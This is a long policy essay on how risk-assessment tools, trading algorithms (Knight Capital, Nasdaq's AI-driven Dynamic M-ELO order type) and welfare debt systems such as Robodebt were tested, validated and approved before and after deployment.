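In 2019 California passed SB 36, which required every pretrial services agency using a risk tool to validate it by July 2021 and again at least every three years. Agencies had to measure how accurately the tool predicted missed court dates and new offences, check it for bias by gender, race and ethnicity, and publish the results. Researchers completed validations of the PSA for San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2021. But SB 36 applied to tools already in use and set no minimum accuracy, so an agency could publish a poor result and keep using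 the tool.

### COMPAS, Loomis and racial error rates

Wisconsin's Supreme Court had faced a similar question three years earlier and required less evidence. The case concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool made by a company then called Northpointe. Its questionnaire is much longer than the PSA's list of factors, and the company treats how it weighs the answers as a trade secret. Wisconsin's corrections department had introduced COMPAS statewide in 2012.

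In 2013, prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the formula was secret, and that a score based on groups of people denied him an individual sentence.

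In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It ruled that judges could consider COMPAS scores but could not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required any report containing the scores to carry a written warning that the formula was secret, that the scores described groups rather than individuals, that some studies had raised concerns about racial disparities, and that nobody had completed a study validating the tool on Wisconsin's population. The court did not make such a study a condition of using COMPAS, and left judges to decide how much its absence mattered.

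Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, where judges used them in pretrial decisions. It compared the scores of more than 7,000 people with their criminal records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

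Northpointe replied that a medium or high score meant much the same thing for Black and white defendants. In ProPublica's data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with such a score reoffended. These percentages are positive predictive values, and a tool meets a simple version of calibration when they are similar across groups.

Both sides' figures were correct. Over the next year, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and a separate team led by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg showed that a tool cannot satisfy both kinds of fairness when groups reoffend at different rates, unless it predicts perfectly.

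For example, suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in group A will be rearrested, and 250 of 1,000 in group B. In each group, a tool flags 60% of the people who will be rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags will be rearrested.

- In group A it correctly flags 300 people, so it must also wrongly flag 200. That is 40% of the 500 people who will not be rearrested.
- In group B it correctly flags 150 people and wrongly flags 100. That is 13% of the 750 people who will not be rearrested.

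The general rule follows from the same arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that will be rearrested, *s* the share of those people that the tool flags, and *v* the positive predictive value. Correct flags make up *s* × *p* of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the people who will not be rearrested gives:

false positive rate = *s* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v*

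If a risk score flags the same share of reoffenders in two groups, and the same share of flagged people reoffend in each, its false positive rates must differ whenever the groups' recidivism rates differ. A developer can equalise the false positive rates only by letting one of those two shares differ between the groups. In Broward County, the recidivism rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

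A court therefore has to choose which errors to equalise, based on who it thinks should bear them, before it can ask a vendor to show that a tool is unbiased. Local validations often avoid this choice by comparing AUCs. Multnomah County's study found similar AUCs for Black, white and Hispanic defendants, but two groups can have identical AUCs and very different false positive rates. All of these measures also use an arrest as evidence of an offence. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in *p* reflects policing, and even a perfectly calibrated score will reproduce it.

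### What judges did with the scores

None of this research shows whether a court is better off with a score. Greiner and colleagues say so in their validation report and note that judges may use an accurate score badly or ignore it.

Kentucky provided the first large comparison of decisions made with and without a score. A 2011 law made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions and required judges to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail unless they had a reason not to. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined more than a million criminal cases from before and after the law took effect. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the changes faded over the next few years as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime both increased. After accounting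 for regional trends, Stevenson found that the tool had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

Stevenson's study compares outcomes before and after the 2011 law, so it can't fully separate the effect of risk scores from the law's other criminal justice reforms or from crime trends that were changing anyway. The fading effect is still a useful warning about pilots, because an evaluation that stopped after six months would have found a much larger change in judges' behaviour than the one that lasted.

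Dane County agreed to a stronger test, a randomised trial run by researchers at Harvard Law School, when its justice council decided to introduce the PSA in 2017. A court employee numbered cases in order of arrival, and the number determined whether the score was available at the hearing, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The commissioner (the judicial officer who decides on bail), the prosecutor and the defence lawyer all received the PSA and its recommendation in half the hearings, and none of them did in the rest. Commissioners always had the police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The trial accepted cases until the end of 2019, and the researchers then waited two years for the outcomes.

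*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results. Commissioners moved modestly towards the tool's recommendations. Among defendants with a rearrest score of 5, for example, 45% were released on a signature when the commissioner could see the PSA, compared with 58% when the commissioner could not. Most of the others received cash bail of $500 or less.

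Rearrest rates were 28% with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The PSA also did not affect violent rearrests, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

The researchers offered two likely explanations. One is that the PSA separated defendants poorly in Dane County, where people with low and high missed-court scores failed to appear at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that bail itself made little difference. They estimated that cash bail would change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants. If that is right, even a much more accurate score could not have achieved much, because the bail decisions it informed had so little effect on what defendants did.

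In a separate analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) tested whether the PSA helped commissioners pick the right people for bail. Nobody can observe what a defendant who received cash bail would have done after a simple release, so the researchers relied on the trial's randomisation. Because of it, the two halves of the trial should contain the same proportion of people who would offend if released. That unknown proportion cancels out when the researchers subtract one half's error rate from the other's.

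They applied this method to 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. Commissioners went against the PSA's recommendation in just over 30% of cases when they had not seen it and in about 25% when they had, but seeing it did not improve their error rate. The researchers also calculated that, for missed court dates and violent arrests, following the PSA automatically would have produced more errors than the commissioners made, mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model given the same task also did worse than the commissioners.

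The trial covered only one county, and the same commissioners handled cases with and without the PSA. After seeing hundreds of scores, they may have begun to apply the same reasoning to defendants whose scores they could not see, which would shrink the measured difference. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from this trial and simulated judges to examine how judges' responses to scores can bias such estimates. The error-rate analysis also gives needless bail and mistaken release equal weight.

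*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial in four Utah counties, covering 9,855 cases that judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. The PSA's recommendations there were more lenient than the judges' decisions, whereas in Dane County they had been harsher than the commissioners'. Without the score, judges imposed cash bail where the tool would have recommended release in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 46.1% when they had the score. Counting only the cases where the tool's recommendation was release, judges imposed cash bail about 80% of the time without seeing the recommendation and about 72% of the time after seeing it.

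The PSA assigns points the same way in Utah and Wisconsin, so the difference between them must come from the local recommendation tables, the defendants and the judges. A trial in one place is therefore weak evidence about another, and so is an accuracy study.

### Unaided judgment and cash bail as the baseline

Defenders of risk scores object that critics hold the scores to a standard that nobody applied to money bail. For decades, judges set bail by intuition or from a fixed schedule of amounts, and no court first required an accuracy statistic such as an AUC. Policy Research Associates note that few studies have found support for money bail. It keeps defendants who can't raise a few hundred dollars in jail regardless of the risk they pose, and can let richer, more dangerous defendants leave.

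There is also evidence that formulas predict better than people. APPR's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) argues that such tools predict reliably. Lovins and Magnuson cite a meta-analysis that compared them directly with professional judgment, although it covered offending in general and not only the pretrial period. In a 2018 study, Kleinberg and his colleagues simulated using a machine-learning model for bail decisions in New York City and estimated that the city could have jailed up to 42% fewer defendants with no increase in crime. The simulation assumed that judges would follow the model, but the judges in Kentucky and Utah often did not follow simpler scores.

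Some places that adopted the PSA jailed fewer people. New Jersey introduced it in 2017 along with reforms that almost eliminated cash bail, and its jail population fell from 15,006 in 2012 to 7,937 in 2019. New Jersey's rearrest and court attendance rates stayed nearly the same after the reforms. In Yakima County, Washington, the release rate rose from 53% to 73% with no significant change in rearrest or court attendance, though the study compared only 250 cases from before the reforms with 250 from after.

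APPR acknowledges that most places changed several things at once and that studies have not isolated the PSA's effect. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, the largest change came at a first hearing held before staff had calculated the score. The researchers suggested that the reform had changed the local culture. In Lucas County, Ohio, later researchers could not reproduce the results of an early study, but they did find improvements in court attendance and rearrest after the county adopted the PSA.

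The Dane County trial partly supports the defenders. It found no benefit from the PSA, but it also estimated that cash bail changes the behaviour of only about one defendant in 20, which counts equally against the system the PSA was meant to improve. If a county had measured the effect of bail first, it might have spent its money on something other than improving decisions about who should pay bail.

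## Trading algorithms from 2010: tests that firms run on themselves

Financial regulators mostly rely on self-certification for trading algorithms instead of approving them. A firm can decide that a program is ready to buy and sell shares if the firm has tested it, limited the damage it can do, and had senior managers sign off on the controls.

Letting firms test their own algorithms is practical because they revise them constantly, and a regulator that had to examine every version would delay a lot of routine work. Trading firms also lose their own money when a program malfunctions, so they have a reason to test well that a court adopting a risk score lacks. Even so, a large American broker tested badly in 2012 and lost more than $460 million.

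### The market access rule

Only certain brokers can send orders directly to a US stock exchange. Before 2010, some of them let clients use this access to trade without any check on the orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, ended the practice in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The rule covers brokers' own trading as well as their clients'.

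The rule requires a broker to run automatic checks on each order before it leaves the broker's systems. These checks must block any order that would take the client or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, and any order whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker chooses the limits. It must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. The broker keeps the certificate in its files and gives it to the SEC only if asked.

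Limits of this kind work even if nobody understands the algorithm, which is an advantage over the accuracy studies that courts relied on for risk scores. A cap of $1 million per order blocks any larger order, whether it comes from a simple formula, a neural network or a trader who typed an extra zero. But the cap only works if the broker connects it to everything that can trade, and nobody outside the firm has to check this in advance.

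### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

The software that failed at Knight Capital was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The SEC (2013) traced the failure to 2005, when Knight moved a section of the router's code earlier in the sequence. The move broke a function that Knight no longer used but left in the router. If switched on, the function would keep sending orders after it had filled the customer's order.

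In late July 2012, Knight updated the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was to start on 1 August. Technicians copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on the old function, so orders for the programme would activate that function's broken code on the eighth server.

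Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent a group of employees 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, so staff may have had no reason to treat them as urgent, but the SEC still considered them an opportunity to fix the problem before trading began.

In the first 45 minutes of trading, Knight's router sent more than 4 million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on the old function there too. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and was left with several billion dollars of unwanted positions. It lost more than $460 million, and a competitor took it over within a year.

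A functional test of the new code would probably not have caught the fault, because the new code did what Knight intended. The fault occurred because a server that nobody had checked unintentionally ran old code.

### What nobody had asked Knight to show

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying them. The case was the first under the market access rule. The table below lists the SEC's eight findings under that rule and suggests evidence that could have revealed each gap earlier. Knight did not have to show any of this evidence to an outsider before trading.

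| The SEC's finding | Evidence that could have revealed it |
|---|---|
| No adequate check just before orders reached the market, such as comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it | A trial with a deliberately faulty router, to see whether anything stopped the surplus orders |
| Financial controls that could not stop orders from taking the whole firm past its capital limits | A simulated breach of the firm-wide limit |
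| No link between the account that received the trades and the automated controls on the firm's total exposure | A list of every account that could receive trades, with the limit that applied to each |
| Inadequate controls on deploying and testing the router's code | A second technician's confirmation that all eight servers ran the same version, and proof that the old function was gone |
| Too little written guidance for staff during a serious incident | A timed drill in which staff had to shut the router down |
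| An annual review that mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended | An analysis of what would happen if each component failed, and of the root causes of earlier incidents |
| No adequate written description of the controls | The description, in enough detail for an outsider to compare it with the system |
| A chief executive's certificate for 2012 that did not say the controls complied with the rule | The certificate |

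The annual review did not assess whether the controls would be enough if the router went wrong, which is the usual weakness of a functional test. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, said brokers should ask of every component "what would happen if the component malfunctions".

The rule already covered most of these points. It required controls, a review and a certificate, and Knight's were inadequate. Anyone who compared the 2012 certificate with the rule could have seen that the key statement was missing, even without knowing anything about software. Self-certification failed here partly because nobody outside the firm had to read the certificate.

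Knight is a single case, however, and the disasters that pre-trade limits prevented leave no comparable public record.

In 2015, the other main American market regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), proposed going further. Its Regulation Automated Trading would have made some futures traders register, set detailed requirements for testing and controls, and required firms to keep their source code available for inspection. The industry objected strongly, above all to giving the government access to source code. In 2020, the CFTC abandoned the plan and adopted short principles that leave futures exchanges to write rules against disruptive electronic trading.

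### Europe's RTS 6

The European Union's rules are more specific about what a firm must test. They are set out in RTS 6, a technical regulation that has applied since January 2018 and supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. Britain kept the rules after leaving the EU. The firm still runs the tests and decides whether its algorithm has passed.

A firm first tests a new algorithm in an environment separate from live trading. It has to check that the algorithm behaves as intended, does not contribute to disorderly trading, and still works when markets are under stress. The firm must also run a conformance test with each exchange or other venue to confirm that the algorithm exchanges messages correctly with the venue's system. An algorithm with a ruinous strategy could pass this conformance test, because it does not assess the strategy.

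The next step is controlled deployment, a form of staged rollout. Before the algorithm goes live, the firm limits the number of financial instruments it may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions, and the number of venues it may use.

Permanent pre-trade controls then apply to every order. They include price collars, which block orders too far from the market price, and caps on an order's value and volume. Firms must also limit how many messages a system sends and how many times a strategy can repeat automatically, a limit meant to stop the kind of loop that ruined Knight.

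Firms must also test whether their systems could handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades they processed in the previous six months. This test measures capacity and gives little evidence of whether the orders make sense. Knight's router might well have passed, since its capacity to send orders was part of the problem.

Once a year, the firm assesses its algorithms, its governance, its plans for operating in an emergency, and its overall compliance. The risk management department leads the work and writes a validation report, which senior management must approve. The internal audit department, if the firm has one, reviews the assessment. This assessment is more demanding than a chief executive's certificate, because the firm must record how it reached its conclusion and a supervisor can ask to see the evidence.

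### What a supervisor found in ten firms

For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) read the latest self-assessments, validation reports and supporting documents from ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. It also requested data and met the firms to discuss particular problems.

All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and most carried out the required conformance tests. Many had placed their controls on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Self-assessments had improved since the regulator's previous review in 2018.

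Some firms went well beyond the minimum. They tested an algorithm with small trades in the live market and studied the results before increasing its activity. When they moved an established algorithm to a new market, they reviewed it as thoroughly as a new one. This resembles the local validation that many American courts postponed for years. Some firms also simulated trading in unusually turbulent periods, and added new periods to the simulations as they occurred.

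The weaker firms had gaps in their evidence. Some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing or compliance staff training. Some simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions. Other firms had tested their algorithms but had no formal testing policy, or had not written down what counted as a material change. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how the vendor had developed the product.

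At some firms, the compliance staff who were supposed to challenge the developers did not know enough about the algorithms to question how they traded, and some had a weak understanding of the controls. The FCA also found that some firms concentrated on whether an algorithm worked, and relied mostly on surveillance after the trades to detect market manipulation or abuse.

The review describes most problems as affecting "some" firms but gives no numbers, so it does not show how common they are. It relied on what firms wrote and said about their algorithms, and does not report any independent tests. Still, someone outside the firms examined their paperwork, which did not happen in time at Knight. The regulator gave each firm individual feedback and, where it thought necessary, had firms attest that they would fix the gaps, so the remedy for weak self-certification still relied partly on self-certification.

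### AI and small changes that add up

RTS 6 requires new tests after a material change to an algorithm. This rule works well enough when programmers release a new version every few months. It is harder to apply to a model that learns from new data, because each update may be too small to count as material on its own.

The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, warned national supervisors in a briefing that a series of small recalibrations could add up to a material change in a model's output without anyone testing it (ESMA, 2026). It defined a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. It said firms should consider retesting after changes such as adding a new data feed, entering a new market, or retraining a machine-learning component.

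The briefing does not specify when a series of small changes to a model counts as a large one. A firm that compares each version only with the one before may never notice the cumulative change, so it would also need to compare each version with a fixed older one. The briefing is not binding, though supervisors may use it when they inspect firms.

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI. ESMA nevertheless told supervisors to look at how firms cover AI in their yearly self-assessments, and said firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. But the law firm CMS points out in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that many AI tools may not be explainable. The EU's AI Act adds little, because it does not class trading as a high-risk use and so does not require the assessment that high-risk systems must pass before going on the market.

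Pre-trade limits are less affected by this difficulty, and the briefing makes them stricter. Supervisors across the EU had examined firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, after a sudden crash in Nordic share prices two years earlier. They found that most firms had such controls but that the quality varied. ESMA now distinguishes "soft blocks", which are warnings that a trader can override, from "hard blocks", which firms must have and which a trader cannot override alone or get around by splitting an order.

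It also expects limits on the value and volume of both a customer's original order and the smaller orders that an algorithm makes from it. Each of Knight's 4 million orders might have looked reasonable alone, but a limit on the total sent for each original order would have stopped most of them.

According to *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, the law firm Macfarlanes' summary of the briefing, firms are also expected to consider the particular risks of reinforcement learning and generative AI when they set these limits. A firm has more reason to limit a model whose behavior it cannot predict.

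### Dynamic M-ELO, a learning system that needed approval

American exchanges, unlike the firms that trade on them, must file proposed rule changes with the SEC, and their rules include how each type of order works. So when Nasdaq wanted a machine-learning model to control one of its order types, it needed the SEC's approval. A broker that used a similar model to time its own orders would have needed only internal approval.

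The order type was the Midpoint Extended Life Order, or M-ELO. It is for investors such as pension funds that want to trade large amounts and care more about price than speed. The order trades at the midpoint between the highest price buyers are offering and the lowest price sellers will accept, but only after a short holding period. The wait helps protect it from faster traders who take advantage of a price that is about to move.

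Nasdaq introduced the M-ELO order in 2018 with a holding period of half a second and cut this to 10 milliseconds in 2020. To support the cut, it recalculated past M-ELO trades as if the wait had been shorter and found an average harm to prices of 0.1 basis points (0.001%). Customers then said that even 10 milliseconds was sometimes too long. A shorter wait can raise the fill rate, roughly the share of an order that trades, but it can also worsen mark-outs, which measure how far the price moves against the investor just after a trade.

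Nasdaq's solution was to vary the wait with market conditions. It filed the proposal for "Dynamic M-ELO" on 21 December 2022, and the SEC approved it on 7 September 2023.

#### Evidence from a simulation

The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2023), which contains the approval, describes how Nasdaq built the model. Developers simulated M-ELO trading from data for the first quarter of 2022. They used 380 of the 6,257 stocks and other securities that traded through M-ELO. These were 6% of the securities but accounted for about 67% of the volume, and some rarely traded.

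The developers trained the model through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to get a higher score. Higher fill rates and lower mark-outs improved the model's score. Every 30 seconds, the model used 142 inputs for each security, such as the gap between buying and selling prices and the number of participants trying to sell, to decide whether to keep the holding period the same or to raise or lower it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds.

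Compared with the fixed 10-millisecond wait, the model increased simulated fill rates by 20.3% and reduced mark-outs by 11.4%. Nasdaq added these figures and reported a combined improvement of 31.7%. The sum is hard to interpret because the two figures measure different things. A version that raised fill rates by 40% and made mark-outs 8.3% worse would get the same total, although many M-ELO users would not want it.

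In its technical paper, Nasdaq also tested a timer that chose the holding period at random. This timer raised simulated fill rates by roughly 22%, about as much as the model did. Most of the gain in fill rates may have come from shorter waits, which do not require AI. If so, the case for the model depends on its mark-outs. In its reasons for approval, the SEC discussed the model's improvement over the fixed wait but not its comparison with the random timer, although the random timer was the more useful baseline for judging what the learning had added.

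A simulation built from old trades is also limited because the investors in the data were responding to a fixed wait. Some would presumably trade differently once the wait began to vary.

#### Limits and a fallback

In normal conditions, the model can set the holding period only between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds, regardless of what it learns. The holding period starts each day at 1.25 milliseconds.

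If prices become unusually unstable, a separate rule overrides the model and sets the wait to 12 milliseconds, longer than the old fixed period. The rule applies when the midpoint price's range over the past three seconds exceeds a threshold, which is set so that the same test would have classed about 1% of the previous day as unstable. For example, if the threshold is three cents and the midpoint has ranged from $10.00 to $10.05, the rule takes effect. It lasts for 750 milliseconds and restarts if the next price change is also unstable.

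The fallback, a 12-millisecond wait, applies in a turbulent market, after a trading halt, and whenever the model fails to send a decision. It does not detect a model that is working normally but making poor choices, so the people who monitor the model's results have to catch those.

#### What two amendments added

Joseph Saluzzi of the broker Themis Trading complained that the first version of Nasdaq's proposal disclosed only some of the 142 inputs. R. T. Leuchtkafer, who wrote to the SEC repeatedly about the proposal, said that the public could not comment properly without the rest.

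In March 2023, Nasdaq supplied the full list in its first amendment. It also described the retraining process, specified which changes would need the SEC's approval, and promised regular performance data (Federal Register, 2023). In a second amendment in July, Nasdaq defined the model's task in the exchange's rules, explained the inputs in simpler terms, and acknowledged that the SEC's existing rules on the reliability of exchange technology covered the systems for developing and retraining the model.

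The second amendment also reported a test for bias. Nasdaq had compared simulated results for the firms responsible for more than 95% of M-ELO activity in early 2022. All of them improved at least somewhat, and no type or size of firm gained unreasonably more than the others. Leuchtkafer objected in August that Nasdaq had left out the remaining firms and had not explained how it chose which firms to include.

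Nasdaq then analysed those firms too. Their results varied more, but each would have had the same or a better fill rate. The SEC's account does not include a corresponding result for their mark-outs. Nasdaq's last letter in the file is dated 6 September, and the SEC approved the order type the next day, so nobody had a practical opportunity to respond to the letter first.

Public comment improved the evidence. Without it, the record would have contained an incomplete list of inputs and no bias test for the smallest users. But only a few people commented, and much of the pressure came from one persistent letter writer.

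#### Retraining without a new approval

Nasdaq retrains the model every week, outside trading hours. Retraining can change how much weight the model gives each input, but not the inputs or goals themselves. Nasdaq discards the new version unless it outperforms the current one on those goals.

Under the approval, Nasdaq must return to the SEC before changing the inputs, the permitted range of holding periods, the size or frequency of adjustments, or the fallback, but it can change the weights without doing so. This arrangement is similar in purpose to the change control plans that the FDA accepts for some medical AI.

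Nasdaq must also keep every past version for the SEC to inspect, and it promised to warn traders before deploying a version that it expected to change fill rates or mark-outs by 10% or more. But for these warnings, Nasdaq compares each version only with the previous one. Suppose each week's retraining improves the overall score by raising fill rates, but makes mark-outs 2% worse. No single update would trigger a warning, yet after 12 weeks mark-outs would be about 27% worse. Nasdaq's monthly statistics could reveal the change, but only after investors had traded with the worse mark-outs. The European regulator described the same problem of accumulated changes in 2026.

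#### Why the SEC said yes

Leuchtkafer's most serious legal objection was that the model made Nasdaq exercise discretion, as a broker does. An exchange must match orders by fixed methods, whereas a broker may use judgment on a customer's behalf. After retraining, the model could treat the same order in the same market conditions differently than it had a few months earlier.

The SEC disagreed. It reasoned that Nasdaq sets the model's weights before each trading day, and that the model then follows a fixed mathematical procedure during the day. The procedure may be complicated, but no employee uses judgment to decide how long a particular order should wait. This answers the objection about human discretion more convincingly than the one about predictability, because customers still cannot work out what the system will do.

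The critics also objected that Nasdaq disclosed less than IEX, a rival exchange that publishes detailed notes on how it calculates a signal that protects orders from sudden price moves. The SEC replied that it had to judge Nasdaq's proposal on its own facts. It accepted that the model's full details were "not readily intelligible" and that predicting a particular holding period would be immensely difficult. It still approved the order type because Nasdaq had explained the model's goals, inputs and training, and because the numerical limits would hold however the model behaved.

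The SEC also considered whether traders could manipulate the model. It agreed with Nasdaq that influencing so many inputs, many of them market-wide, would be complex and would probably cost traders more than they gained. M-ELO accounted for only about 0.12% of the value of trading in US-listed shares in July 2023. Nasdaq also promised to watch for manipulation and to check the model periodically for bias.

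This reasoning suits the low stakes, because the worst normal outcome for an investor is a wait of 2.5 milliseconds instead of 0.25, or the reverse, and investors can choose another kind of order. An equivalent numerical limit would be much harder to write for a system whose output is a diagnosis or a decision to stop someone's benefits. The limits cap the harm, but they do not show that the order type works better than the old one. For evidence of that, the SEC relied on simulated results and did not require a trial in live trading.

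#### Results after launch

Nasdaq began introducing Dynamic M-ELO in April 2024 and finished in mid-May. *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type* (Basar, 2024) reports that Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, told investors in July that volume and fill rates had each risen by 20%. The fill-rate increase is close to the one from the simulation, but Basar does not say which months or orders Friedman was comparing.

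Nasdaq's own monthly statistics suggested the opposite. Fill rates fell in all seven categories of order size between March 2024, the last full month of the old version, and May. They dropped from 86.0% to 80.0% for orders of up to 100 shares, from 41.3% to 36.5% for orders of 1,001 to 2,000 shares, and from 10.9% to 10.3% for the largest orders. Mark-outs improved for the smallest trades, stayed the same in one category and got worse in the other six, though by no more than 0.2 basis points, if that is the unit Nasdaq used.

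Two months of figures are not enough to reach a conclusion. The rollout was still under way for two weeks of May. New users may also have brought orders that were harder to fill, which could lower the average even if the model helped each order. General market volatility is a less likely explanation, because it was similar in both months. The simulation also left out thousands of securities, and its results may have been too optimistic for them.

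Nasdaq also seemed not to be keeping exactly to the terms of the approval. In the spring of 2024, it told traders that the wait might temporarily return to the old 10 milliseconds for securities affected by a stock market listing or a corporate action, such as a share split. The approved rules allowed waits of up to 2.5 milliseconds, or 12 in the fallback, but not 10. The May report also lacked the promised statistics on how often the model changed the holding period. Neither lapse probably did much harm, but the SEC had cited both the limits and the promised reporting in its reasons for approval.

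Leuchtkafer sent the SEC seven more letters between June 2024 and January 2025. The SEC's list of comments for that period contains no reply from Nasdaq.

Nasdaq could easily have collected better evidence during the launch, because it moved securities to the new system in stages. If it had chosen the order at random, which the approval did not require, it could have compared fill rates and mark-outs between securities already using the model and those still on the fixed wait.

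## Welfare and unemployment systems from 2013: what officials asked before launch

Welfare agencies have less reason than trading firms to look for errors before launch. When an automated system wrongly finds an overpayment, the agency records a saving, at least at first, and leaves the claimant to prove the mistake.

Michigan began using an automated system to detect unemployment fraud in 2013, and Australia's Robodebt scheme started two years later. Robodebt is much better documented because a Royal Commission and then an anti-corruption agency obtained the emails and drafts behind it.

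### The advice on Robodebt in 2014

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid the benefits, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and the law. DHS had long compared the income claimants declared with the annual earnings employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch did not prove an overpayment, so compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the riskiest files a year. They contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked the employer for pay details. They spread annual income evenly over the fortnights only in limited circumstances, often with the claimant's agreement.

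In 2014, DHS staff proposed to make this last resort the default. Software would show claimants their annual earnings online and ask them to explain any mismatch. If they didn't, the software would average the earnings over the period and calculate a debt. The plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, and DHS expected it to save A$1.2 billion.

A DHS lawyer was worried about the accuracy of the debts as early as July 2014. His division proposed that the department tell claimants about a possible debt without quoting an amount. Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch, wrote that this "would appear to defeat the purpose", according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

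DSS sought its own advice, and on 7 November its policy officials replied that averaging did not accord with the legislation and that the resulting debts could be wrong in law. They could not see how anyone would defend such decisions in a tribunal or court. On 18 December, a DSS lawyer gave one sentence of formal advice, saying that a debt calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody at DSS passed this on to DHS before Christmas.

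DHS had meanwhile tried averaging on past records. In November, an analysis of cases from 2010–11 produced a debt in 94% of them. The analysis could not show whether the debts were real, because averaging had produced them. A planning document in December recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%. This should have prompted more questions, because an average increase of that size could mean that every debt was slightly too high, or that some people who owed nothing would get a large bill. DHS could have found out by taking files that its officers had already reviewed using employers' pay details, averaging the incomes in them, and counting the people whose debts appeared only after averaging.

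The draft budget proposal that month ended with a checklist stating that the legal risk had been assessed and that no legislation was required. The anti-corruption commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted a DHS lawyer about the draft or the checklist.

Tenille Collins, an assistant director who worked on the proposal, had reservations about putting it forward without testing it with "policy, legal or external stakeholders", according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023). Ryman shared her reservations but felt there was no time.

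In January 2015, Ryman asked DHS's lawyers whether the department could require people to respond online, and whether it could apply the result automatically if they did nothing. The lawyers answered those questions but did not discuss the most important point, whether averaging was lawful.

A few days later, DSS told DHS in writing that its lawyers had confirmed that the method did not comply with social security law. Ryman drafted a rebuttal arguing that no legislation set out how to calculate a debt. He sent it to two colleagues and asked, "Hand on heart time – any exposure?" Collins replied that she didn't think there was any.

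### What Cabinet saw

The next document, a February 2015 briefing for ministers called the Executive Minute, repeated the warnings. It said the plan would need a change in the law and, according to James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt*, acknowledged that tax office data could not reliably produce accurate fortnightly figures. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed it on 20 February and agreed that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary legal changes.

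The budget proposal drafted by 3 March no longer included the warnings. It said that no legislation was required, did not mention averaging, and falsely stated that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income. In its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission rejected the idea that the plan had really changed in those two weeks. The proposal still covered 866,857 reviews, and its estimated savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion.

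Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the measure on 25 March, as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the Royal Commission found the proposal misleading because it did not disclose the averaging or the legal obstacles. The committee could have refused the measure, but without this information it had little reason to ask about accuracy or the law.

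In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager responsible for the proposal, engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers while the departments were preparing the proposal. The commission made a similar finding against Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, for misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It found that Morrison and three other officials had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

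### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and then claims benefits for the next 13, correctly declaring no income each time. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including those in which the person earned nothing.

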